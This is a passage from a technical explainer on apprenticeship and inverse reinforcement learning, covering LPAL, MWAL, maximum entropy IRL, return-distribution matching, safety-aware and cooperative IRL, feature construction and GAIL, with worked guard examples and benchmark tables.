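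Syed's thesis also identifies cases in which MWAL needs no mixture. If the lexicographically optimal strategy beats the expert by a different amount on each feature, the last policy alone eventually achieves the full value of the game. The guard with the doorway does not meet this condition, because its best mixture beats the expert by the same amount on both rooms, and neither the doorway nor room 2 is good enough by itself.

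### The LPAL program

The second algorithm of 2008, LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), does away with the rounds. It keeps the 2007 assumption that the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The features, which Syed and colleagues rename basis reward functions, may depend on the action as well as the state. With R_i(s, a) for the i-th of them and μ̂_{E,i} for the estimate of the expert's total on it, the program is

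maximise B over B and x, subject to

Σ_{s,a} R_i(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂_{E,i} ≥ B for i = 1, …, k,

and the Bellman flow constraints on x.

The first sum is the apprentice's total on basis reward i, so the apprentice's total exceeds the expert's by at least B on every basis reward. Normalising the solution x in each state directly gives a stationary policy for the apprentice.

If we again ignore walking time, the linear program returns a lead of 0.136 on the 0-to-1 scale for the guard with the doorway. This is the exact value of the game, which MWAL only approaches.

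The change of variables makes the problem smaller. A 256 by 256 grid with four actions has 4 to the power 65,536 deterministic policies, a number with 39,457 digits. For the same grid, LPAL needs 262,144 variables for the state-action pairs and one for B. It has 65,536 flow equations and, with 64 features, 64 inequalities that compare the apprentice with the expert.

### Why the program's policy is good enough

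Let v* be the value of the game, the largest lead over the expert's true totals that any policy can achieve on every basis reward. It cannot be negative, because the expert's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints and gives a lead of zero.

Suppose every estimate μ̂_{E,i} is within ε of the expert's true total μ_{E,i}. A policy that achieves v* against the true totals leads the estimates by at least v* − ε, so its occupancy measure, together with B = v* − ε, satisfies all the constraints. The program's solution B* is at least as large. The apprentice's policy π_A therefore satisfies, for every i,

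μ_i(π_A) ≥ μ̂_{E,i} + B* ≥ (μ_{E,i} − ε) + (v* − ε) = μ_{E,i} + v* − 2ε.

Averaging these inequalities with the true weights gives

V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε.

This is MWAL's guarantee without the error from stopping after finitely many rounds. If the solver stops slightly short of the best B, the guarantee falls by the same amount. Noise in the estimates can make B* negative, for instance when no policy can reach the estimated totals. The program always has a solution, though, and the bound still holds.

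### Fast on grids

Syed and colleagues tested the algorithms on square grids similar to those of 2004, again with one feature per region. The expert was optimal, and the algorithms received its exact feature totals. They measured how long the apprentice took to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value. The times below are in seconds, averaged over ten trials on an ordinary desktop computer of the period. The MWAL column gives times for the faster of two standard variants, which plans by policy iteration.

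| Grid | Regions | MWAL | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 85 | 3,652 | 31 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 352 | 847 | 16 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

LPAL was the fastest in every test, but its lead over MWAL depended mainly on the number of features. With 64 regions it was between 2.5 and 7 times as fast, and enlarging the grid did not widen the gap. With 2,304 regions it was about 126 times as fast. MWAL evaluates each policy separately on every feature, so 36 times as many features took it about 40 times as long. Each extra feature adds only one inequality to LPAL's linear program. LPAL's time fell between 576 and 2,304 regions, and Syed and colleagues suggest that additional constraints often make a linear program easier to solve.

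MWAL-Dual was usually by far the slowest, probably because it restarts the solver from scratch in every round. It was faster than ordinary MWAL only at 2,304 regions, since it can compute all the feature totals quickly from the occupancy measure.

These results also revise Abbeel and Ng's expectation about small MDPs. Their 2004 grid had 16,384 states, and LPAL solved problems of that size in 80 seconds. Theory alone would not have predicted this speed, because a typical worst-case bound for a solver grows as the 3.5 power of the number of variables and constraints, which for the largest grid is on the order of 10¹⁹ operations.

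The stopping rule, if anything, favours MWAL. Checking for 95 per cent of the expert's value requires the true reward, which an apprentice doesn't have. In practice, MWAL would have to run for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and its theoretical bound on that number is very conservative.

However, the grids test only one kind of problem. Every cell belongs to exactly one region, so any policy's feature totals add up to 1/(1 − γ), and a policy that exceeds the expert's total in one region must fall short in another. The value of the game is therefore 0, and only an exact match with the expert achieves it. The timings show how quickly each algorithm can match an optimal expert, but they cannot show which one improves more on a poor expert.

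### Worse at improving on a poor driver

A driving test addressed that question, using the simulated motorway and three features from 2007. Each of three experts was as good as possible on one feature and mediocre or worse on the other two. The "fast" expert, for example, drove at top speed but had 1.1 collisions and 10 off-road events per second.

When the true reward depended only on the expert's best feature, MWAL and LPAL both equalled the expert. Syed and colleagues then drew 10,000 random weightings and averaged the values:

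| Expert | Expert's value | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both algorithms beat every expert, but LPAL's improvement was only 28 to 39 per cent of MWAL's.

The 10,000 weightings make the test sound broader than it is. Value is linear in the weights, so averaging over many symmetric draws gives the value under the average weights, which are equal. The test in effect uses a single reward that counts all three features equally. (The published values are too high for weights that sum to 1, where the average could not exceed about 6.7. They fit weights drawn separately between 0 and 1, for which the ceiling is 10. This affects the scale but not the ranking.)

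The two algorithms have the same guarantee, which here does not ensure any improvement over the expert. As with the fast expert of 2007, each expert already does as well as possible on one feature, so v* is 0. Any policy that equals the expert on that feature and is no worse on the others solves LPAL's program with B = 0. A policy that drives at top speed and still hits other vehicles is therefore as good a solution as one that drives at top speed and avoids as many as it can. Syed and colleagues describe LPAL's weakness as a failure to break ties well when several policies are better than the expert's. They also suspect that MWAL's true guarantee might be stronger than the one they could prove.

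Syed later speculated in a thesis that the difference comes from lexicographic optimality, the stricter criterion that also raises the second-smallest lead and those after it. But the thesis also contains games in which multiplicative weights misses the lexicographic optimum. In those games, the best strategy scores a on two rows and 2a on the third, while the algorithm's average strategy scores only about a on all three. The third row's weight shrinks so quickly that it doesn't affect the planner's replies.

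Solving more linear programs could break the ties. Syed describes a method by Miltersen and Sørensen that finds a lexicographically optimal strategy by solving a series of linear programs, each of which holds the earlier leads fixed and raises the next. Even one additional program would help LPAL. It would maximise the sum of the leads while keeping every lead at B* or above. No other available policy could then do at least as well as the result on every feature and better on one. In the earlier example where the designer was unsure of the sign of the room 2 feature, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) tie at a lead of 0, and the second program would choose (0.75, 0.5).

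In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) change the objective because they argue that planning only for the worst reward, as LPAL does, can make an apprentice far too cautious. A robot might avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. Their method, BROIL, keeps the flow constraints but samples rewards from a probability distribution based on the demonstrations. It then maximises a weighted average of the policy's mean performance over all the samples and its mean over the worst few per cent of them. The user sets the weights, and the problem remains a linear program. Any weight on the overall mean also separates policies that LPAL would treat as equal, provided they perform differently under the sampled rewards. In their experiments, BROIL achieved better average and worst-case performance than earlier cautious and risk-neutral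 methods.

Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for problems with many states or features, and MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal for the true reward.

### The price of an exact program

LPAL needs every transition probability, because these are the coefficients in its flow constraints. Syed considers this a significant drawback of the linear programming approach. MWAL doesn't need a full model, because it can use any planner, including one that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

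The linear program needs one variable for every state-action pair. If a state is described by ten quantities with ten levels each, there are ten billion possible states. Continuous quantities, such as a car's exact position, must first be divided into a finite number of levels. Later methods therefore approximate the program or sample parts of it instead of solving it in full.

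## What matched feature counts leave undetermined

The algorithms of 2004 to 2008 treat two policies with the same feature expectations as equally good. This is correct if the true reward is linear in the features and only the average result matters. Several later objections start from a case where one of these conditions fails.

### Many policies fit the same counts

In the guard example, a robot that tosses a coin at the start of each shift and then stays in one room exactly matches the patrolling expert's feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a shift has value to the owner only if both rooms are watched during it. The expert then gets full value on every shift, while the coin-tossing robot gets none. This is consistent with the 2004 guarantee, which covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, because the owner's reward depends on the whole shift. A designer who foresaw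 the requirement could record in the state how long each room has gone unwatched and add a feature for long gaps, so that the coin-tossing robot would no longer match the expert.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out that many policies lead to the same feature counts, just as many rewards can explain one policy. When the expert's behaviour is not optimal, matching its feature counts takes a mixture of policies, and many mixtures can match them. They noted that Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose among these mixtures.

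Their own rule is to choose the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy (the standard measure of randomness) among those whose average feature counts equal the expert's. If each action has only one possible outcome, this distribution gives a path ζ with feature counts f(ζ) the probability P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ))/Z, where w is a weight vector and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward w · f(ζ) are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The algorithm repeatedly changes w in the direction of the expert's counts minus the model's, until the counts agree. The result is a single stochastic policy, and the 2004 guarantee covers it because its counts match the expert's.

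In a ten-step shift where the guard can start in either of two adjoining rooms and stay or switch at each later step, there are 1,024 possible paths. The maximum entropy match gives them all the same probability, as if the guard tossed a fair coin at every step to choose a room. The chance of spending the whole shift in one room is 2/1,024, or about 0.2 per cent, so this guard nearly always visits both rooms, as the owner requires. But it doesn't patrol as the expert does. If the expert strictly alternates between the rooms, starting in room 1, the model gives that path a probability of only 1/1,024.

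*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why to prefer the distribution with the greatest entropy. If the expert's true distribution could be any that fits the feature counts, the maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected log loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to what actually happens. Choosing it limits the worst error in predicting the expert, but guarantees nothing about rewards that the features cannot express.

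Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route shared 72.4 per cent, and two other learning methods reached 75.3 and 77.7 per cent. The gains are statistically significant but small. Neither of the other learning methods was an alternative way to choose among policies that match the expert's feature counts, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of maximum entropy.

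For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the exponential of a path's return by the path's transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show that this can favour reckless behaviour. In a variant of their example, a safe path returns 1, and a shortcut returns 3 or −100 with equal probability. The weights before normalising are e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the safe path, e³/2 ≈ 10.0 for the lucky shortcut and practically zero for the unlucky one. The resulting policy takes the shortcut 79 per cent of the time, although the shortcut's average return is −48.5, because the approximation treats good luck as something the agent can choose. Ziebart's later version corrects this by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows at each step. It still requires the policy to match the expert's feature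 expectations.

### Averages hide risk

Even when the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature expectations can differ in how much their reward varies. Under the weights (0.8, 0.2), the patrolling guard earns 0.5 on every shift, while the coin-tossing guard earns 0.8 on half its shifts and 0.2 on the rest. Both average 0.5, but an owner who cannot tolerate a bad night would prefer the patrolling guard. Human experts in finance or driving often take such risks into account.

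*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore asks the apprentice to match the expert's whole distribution of returns. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For the two guards this distance is 0.3, because the coin-tossing guard's return on every shift differs by 0.3 from the patrol's 0.5. If the distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes differ by at most ε/α.

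The setting has finitely many states and actions, a horizon of H steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In the main results, the apprentice knows the reward, unlike in the work from 2004 to 2008. The only unknown is the expert's attitude to risk.

A policy that looks only at the current state and time step can match any expert's occupancy measure, but not always the expert's return distribution. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step problem in which every such policy's return distribution is at least 0.5 away from the expert's. The expert's choices may depend on past rewards, as when an investor who is already ahead stops taking risks. Lazzati and Metelli therefore use policies that also consider the reward collected so far. Rounding each reward to a multiple of a fixed width keeps the number of possible totals manageable and adds at most H times that width to the distance.

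If the transition probabilities are known, their algorithm has two steps:

1. Compute the return of each demonstration, which gives an estimate of the expert's return distribution.
2. Solve a linear program for the policy whose return distribution is closest to the estimate. The program uses flow constraints like those of 2008, on states that include the reward so far.

After on the order of (H²/ε²) ln(1/δ) demonstrations, the result is within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of demonstrations doesn't depend on how many states or actions there are, because when the reward is known, each demonstration provides a single value, its return. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second algorithm clones the expert's action frequencies in the enlarged states. Its bound grows with the number of states and with H⁶/ε³.

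Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on 50 small random problems with experts who reacted to the past. After 10,000 demonstrations, ordinary behavioural cloning still had an average distance of 0.068, compared with 0.005 for the new cloning algorithm and 0.011 for the linear program. When the expert ignored the past, ordinary cloning did best, at 0.003. For an unknown reward, they prove that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough to estimate the return distribution under every possible reward at once. They extend their methods to rewards that are linear in known features, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the matching policy in the general case.

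In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) assume that the unknown reward may itself be random. They compare return distributions by first-order stochastic dominance, where one distribution dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. Neither guard dominates the other, because only the patrolling guard is certain to exceed 0.3 and only the coin-tossing guard ever exceeds 0.6. Their algorithm looks for a distribution of rewards under which the expert's returns come as close as possible to dominating the learner's. It trains the policy on a risk measure that the experimenter fixes beforehand, so the policy's attitude to risk does not come entirely from the demonstrations.

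### Demonstrations that never fail

Experts usually demonstrate how to succeed, and failures can be too harmful to demonstrate. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) found that an apprentice can learn a dangerous policy from safe demonstrations. On an 8-by-8 grid with some unsafe cells, the expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but none of its 10,000 demonstrations did. The learned reward was high at the goal but nearly the same in the unsafe cells as in neighbouring ones, and the resulting policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell.

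Matching only partly explains this figure. A policy that fails in a quarter of its runs would almost never produce 10,000 safe runs in a row, so the demonstrations must have been selected for safety, and their average does not estimate the expert's true feature expectations. Zhou and Li's version of the 2004 algorithm also returns the newest policy when the margin is small, but the guarantee covers only a mixture of policies.

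Their remedy requires the designer to state a safety limit, such as "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most p*". They write it in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for such statements. A program called a model checker then computes the probability for a given policy from the transition model. If it exceeds p*, a second program produces a counterexample, a set of failing paths whose combined probability is above the limit. The learning loop, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, works as follows:

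1. Put a policy known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell, into a safe set. Learn a first candidate by ordinary apprenticeship learning. Set a number k to 1 and its lower limit to 0.
2. Check the candidate. If it is safe and within ε of the expert's feature expectations, return it. If it is safe but farther away, add it to the safe set, raise the lower limit to the current k and reset k to 1.
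3. If the candidate is unsafe, store its counterexample. If k is practically at its lower limit, stop and return the safe policy closest to the expert. Otherwise move k halfway towards the limit.
4. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximise the smallest value of w · [ k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_c) ], where π and π′ run over the safe set and c over the counterexamples. Solve the MDP for these weights and return to step 2.

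With k = 1, step 4 is the max-margin step from 2004, applied only to the safe policies. Lowering k gives more weight to separating the safe policies from the failures. Zhou and Li prove that the returned policy satisfies the limit and is at least as close to the expert as the initial safe policy is. The loop could still meet this guarantee by returning the initial policy, which may do nothing useful.

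On the grid, the learned policy had a risk of 19.0 per cent when the limit was 20 per cent, and 4.2 per cent when the limit was 5 per cent. Zhou and Li also ran tests on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the policy must balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps without letting the pole tilt too far near the edge. In mountain-car, it must drive a car out of a valley within 66 steps while obeying speed limits near both edges.

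| Task and method | Risk | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, no limit | 49.1% | 165 |
| Cart-pole, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Cart-pole, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Cart-pole, safest policy | 0% | 8 |
| Mountain-car, no limit | 69.2% | 54 |
| Mountain-car, limit 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| Mountain-car, limit 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| Mountain-car, limit 20% | 4.9% | never arrives |

More steps are better in cart-pole and fewer are better in mountain-car. Moderate limits reduce performance only slightly in either task, but strict ones reduce it a lot. Zhou and Li calculated the risks for both tasks using a transition model they built from sampled data, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

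### Demonstrating in order to teach

An expert who knows how the learner draws conclusions can sometimes do better than just acting well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes teaching as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward. In the apprenticeship version, the human demonstrates first and the robot then acts alone. The robot's best policy is the optimal one for its average estimate of the reward's unknown parameter.

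Their theorem states that in some of these games, optimal behaviour is not the best demonstration, because if the robot responds as well as possible to a human who just maximises immediate reward, the human can gain by doing something else.

The proof is an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human's items are worth 0.02 less and the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

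One of each is the better demonstration when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). The lower limit comes from solving 1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1 − θ), and the upper limit follows by symmetry. A human who only maximises immediate reward would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

For linear rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a simple way to find an instructive demonstration. The human chooses the path τ that maximises

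w · f(τ) − η‖μ_w − f(τ)‖₂²,

where f(τ) holds the path's feature counts, μ_w holds the counts that the robot would expect from someone with weights w, and η sets how much reward the human gives up to teach.

They tested this on a navigation grid with 3 or 10 features and 500 random rewards per condition. The robot inferred the reward by the maximum entropy method and then started from a random cell. It performed significantly better after instructive demonstrations than after optimal ones. In one example, the optimal demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both areas of high reward. The human was simulated and knew the robot's algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach this well.

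A demonstration designed to teach helps a robot that infers a reward and has to use it somewhere new, but it can harm a robot that only matches features. With weights (0.8, 0.2), an optimal guard never leaves room 1, so the robot learns nothing about room 2 from the guard's demonstration. An expert might spend a tenth of each shift in room 2 to show that it matters too. This would help a robot that infers the reward and later finds room 1 locked, but a robot that matches the expert's totals in the original building would copy the detour and earn 0.74 instead of 0.8.

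### Telling the apprentice from the expert

Paul Christiano's post on Arbital, which gave the star-collecting example, compares the 2004 max-margin algorithm with a proposal for training an AI system to be indistinguishable from a person. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the proposal as a game in which a human performs a task, a learner tries to pass as the human, and an evaluator guesses which of the two produced each result. In the max-margin algorithm, the planner corresponds to the learner and the support vector machine to the evaluator.

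Christiano considers the correspondence essentially perfect, apart from two simplifying assumptions in the 2004 work. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features, so a linear classifier is enough, and that the planner can do as well as the human under any such reward, so the learner can eventually pass for the human.

Without the second assumption, the learner may be unable to match the human, so in the proposal the human also tries to pass as the learner while still completing the task. Training can succeed only if both can do the task in some way that the evaluator cannot attribute to either one. What they can both do may be less than what either can do alone. For example, a human who can only walk and a robot that can only crawl share no way of moving.

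Arbital's *Against mimicry* shows what can go wrong if only the learner adapts. In its example, a human stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail exactly as the human does. People would want the robot to succeed slowly, but the human never does that. So if the robot aims to maximise the probability of doing the same thing as the human, or to be as hard as possible to tell apart from the human, it should always fail.

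The result of feature matching depends on which features the designer chooses. Suppose the designer uses separate features for fast success, slow success and collapse, and the human's averages are (0.95, 0, 0.05). The robot comes closest in Euclidean distance by letting the pile collapse 52.5 per cent of the time. If the designer instead uses a single feature for stacked blocks, the robot can match the human's average exactly by succeeding slowly 95 per cent of the time.

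Christiano names several practical problems with the three-player game. The human has to understand how the evaluator recognises the learner. With a linear classifier this may be as easy as reading the weights, but a more complex evaluator would need to be transparent, explain its judgements or let the human learn by trial and error. Even then, a person may find it hard to move as a machine does. One suggested remedy is for the human to direct an AI-controlled character with simple instructions such as "move to this point". Experience with generative adversarial networks, which also train a generator against a discriminator, suggests that the evaluator and the learner must stay roughly equal in skill. The procedure also takes a lot of human labour, at least for learners that need many rounds.

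The posts report no experiments, so how well the game would work is an open question. Christiano thinks the main problem with mimicry is that imitating a human is often harder than reaching the goal by other means. *Against mimicry* suggests that when a learner cannot match the human, it should instead maximise either a reward inferred from the human's behaviour or a rater's score for each action. Inferring a reward brings back the ambiguity that Abbeel and Ng avoided by matching features.

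## From hand-chosen features to learned ones, from 2010

The algorithms of 2004 to 2008 all take the list of features as given. A list that is too short can miss part of the true reward. Giving every state-action pair its own feature avoids this, but the apprentice must then match the expert's whole occupancy measure. A small set of recordings contains no information about most pairs, and Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an exact match would mean never visiting a state-action pair that happens to be missing from the recordings.

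Suppose room 1 in the guard example has 100 floor squares, and one recorded shift includes 50 steps there. That recording is enough for a usable estimate of a single feature for attention to room 1. With a feature for each square, at least half the estimates are zero, so an apprentice that matches them never stands on those squares, even though the owner wouldn't mind.

### Building features from simpler ones

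In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) ask the designer only for a large collection of simple component features. Their algorithm, FIRL, picks the components relevant to the expert's behaviour and joins them into logical conjunctions. It returns these features along with a reward, which a planner can reuse in any environment where the components are defined.

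Conjunctions matter because a linear reward cannot make the value of one feature depend on another. For example, a driver might like speed except near police cars. With one feature for high speed (weight w₁) and another for a nearby police car (weight w₂), speeding up changes the reward by w₁ whether or not the police are near, so no choice of weights fits this driver. Adding a third feature that equals 1 only when both conditions hold, with a weight w₃ below −w₁, makes speeding near police lower the reward.

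The highway test used two such drivers. The "lawful" expert avoids speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" avoids speeding near police cars. The figures below are for lawful / outlaw:

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 2.41 / 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% / 24.2% | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.31 / 2.38 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% / 27.2% | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
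| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% / 39.3% | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% / 41.4% | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.05 / 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's method is designed to match feature expectations, but here it came barely closer than chance. This doesn't contradict the 2004 guarantee, which covers a mixture of policies on the road where the apprentice learned. Levine and colleagues show the learned policies on a new stretch of highway, where success depends on the learned reward. FIRL matched the features closely but chose a different action from the expert nearly a quarter of the time, as one would expect if several actions often work equally well.

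MMPBoost, a rival method, also builds new features, using decision trees, but it doesn't discard irrelevant ones. It did no better than maximum margin planning. When the researchers started it with only the low-speed feature, it matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly, but it still sped in the right lane at times, and its feature distance was 0.088.

FIRL assumes that the expert acts optimally. A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun dropped this assumption in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* and let the reward be a smooth nonlinear function of the features. Their algorithm learns a relevance weight for each feature and gives similar rewards to states that differ only in irrelevant features. They note that a reward fitted separately to each state would probably have no meaningful structure and could not carry over to new states.

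They tested this on 32-by-32 grids scattered with coloured objects. A state was good if it lay within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, bad if it was near only the first colour, and neutral otherwise. With 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the learned rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward. FIRL did consistently worse, probably because the examples were imperfect. The projection method and MWAL did worse still.

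### One gradient step in place of a full plan

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, kept hand-chosen features and changed the search for a policy. Their policy π_θ can be a neural network, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. For any class of permitted rewards, the apprentice minimises the expert's largest lead:

δ(π) = max over rewards in the class of [ V(π_E) − V(π) ].

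They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If δ(π) is zero or less, the apprentice does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class. The older objectives are special cases. For the linear class, whose weights have Euclidean length at most 1, δ is the distance ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂. For the convex class, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, δ is the apprentice's largest shortfall on any single feature, which LPAL minimises.

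To find the gradient for the linear class, write d = μ_E − μ(π_θ) and differentiate its length:

∇‖d‖₂ = Σ_i (d_i/‖d‖₂) ∇d_i = −Σ_i ŵ_i ∇μ_i(π_θ), where ŵ = d/‖d‖₂.

The last sum is the gradient of the policy's value under the weights ŵ, with ŵ held fixed. For a small step, reducing the distance is therefore the same as improving the policy under ŵ. These weights point from the apprentice to the expert, as in the projection method. The projection method would then solve the whole MDP for these weights, whereas Ho and colleagues change the policy slightly and recompute the weights.

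For the convex class, δ is the largest of the d_i. If feature j alone has the largest shortfall, it still does after a small enough change in θ, so the gradient is −∇μ_j(π_θ), with all the weight on feature j. When several features tie, the maximum has no unique gradient, but any weighted average of the tied features' gradients is a valid subgradient.

Suppose the guard's current policy has feature expectations (0.6, 0.1) and the expert has (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (−0.1, 0.4), so the linear class gives weights (−0.24, 0.97) and the convex class gives (0, 1). Both steps increase attention to room 2, but only the linear class penalises the excess in room 1.

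Either way, the apprentice needs the gradient of an ordinary expected return. The probability p of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, which don't depend on θ, and action probabilities, which do. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the expected return is the average over trajectories of the return times Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t). Rewards earned before step t drop out of the t-th term, because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the actions in any state: Σ_a π_θ ∇log π_θ = ∇Σ_a π_θ = ∇1 = 0. This leaves

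∇V_w(π_θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Q_w(s_t, a_t) ],

where Q_w(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The apprentice can estimate everything in this formula by running its policy, without knowing the transition probabilities.

Such estimates are noisy, so Ho and colleagues also give a version based on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each step can change the action probabilities. Neither version is certain to find the best policy, because the problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in θ, and the guarantee covers only a local minimum.

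In practice the local minima were good. On 64-by-64 grids, using exact gradients, the simpler version reached at least 98 per cent of LPAL's performance. With 65,536 states it took about 4 minutes, compared with an average of 10 for LPAL. On a simulated highway the TRPO version learned three driving styles from 610 sensor readings, far too many for a table of states. Ho and colleagues call the behaviour comparable to the human demonstrations, which overstates the match for the evasive style, where the human averaged 149.5 kilometres per hour and the apprentice 110.4.

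### A classifier in place of the features

Gradient steps let the policy use hundreds of observations, but the reward still depended on a designer's list. Ho and Ermon's second paper of 2016 removed the list. They start with every possible reward function r(s, a) and charge each one a penalty p(r). Leaving aside a bonus for randomness, the resulting policy minimises

max over r of [ V_r(π_E) − V_r(π) − p(r) ].

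The choice of penalty, which they call a regulariser, determines the algorithm. If p is constant, a reward can magnify any difference in visits without limit, so only an exact match of occupancy measures will do. If p is zero for weighted sums of chosen features and infinite for everything else, the formula becomes δ(π), and the linear class gives feature expectation matching. Ho and Ermon designed a third penalty that depends on the expert's data and turns the maximum into the score of a classifier:

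max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s, a))].

D(s, a) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the apprentice, and E sums over the discounted visits of each policy. If the apprentice visits a pair x times and the expert y times, the best value is D = x/(x + y). When the two occupancy measures match, D is 1/2 everywhere and the classifier can only guess. The method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps:

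1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the classifier, a neural network, to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Take one TRPO step on the policy with the reward −log D(s, a), which is high where the classifier sees the expert.

In theory this matches the whole occupancy measure, so it should have the same trouble with unrecorded pairs. An unrestricted classifier could memorise the recordings and label everything else as the apprentice's. A network of limited size tends to give similar outputs for similar pairs, so what it learns from the recordings can extend to unrecorded pairs, as it did with a short list of features.

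### Scores from 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained each expert on the true reward and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and the gradient method of Ho and colleagues with the linear class (feature expectation matching, FEM) and the convex class (game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, GTAL). FEM, GTAL and GAIL had equal time in the environment. The table gives average returns for the smallest number of demonstrations on seven of the tasks:

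| Task (demonstrations) | Random | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 19 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car (1) | −200 | −99 | −137 | −101 | −115 | −102 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
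| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

GAIL's advantage is large on the harder tasks, but FEM, a linear method, equalled the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations. On the classic control tasks, Ho and Ermon's figures show ties on Cartpole and FEM slightly ahead on Mountain Car for three of the four dataset sizes, although they write that GAIL always did better on all three tasks. On Reacher, an arm-pointing task, cloning from four demonstrations scored −11 and GAIL −67, which is worse than a random policy's −43.

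More demonstrations didn't improve FEM's scores where it failed. On Humanoid, its score stayed between 5,093 and 5,192 as the number of demonstrations rose from 80 to 240. On Ant, it fell from −2,053 with four demonstrations to −5,122 with 25. This pattern is consistent with features that miss part of the reward, but a policy stuck in a poor local minimum could produce it too. The test also doesn't show how FEM would have done with better features.

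GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, it used 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million steps. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the expert from the true reward.

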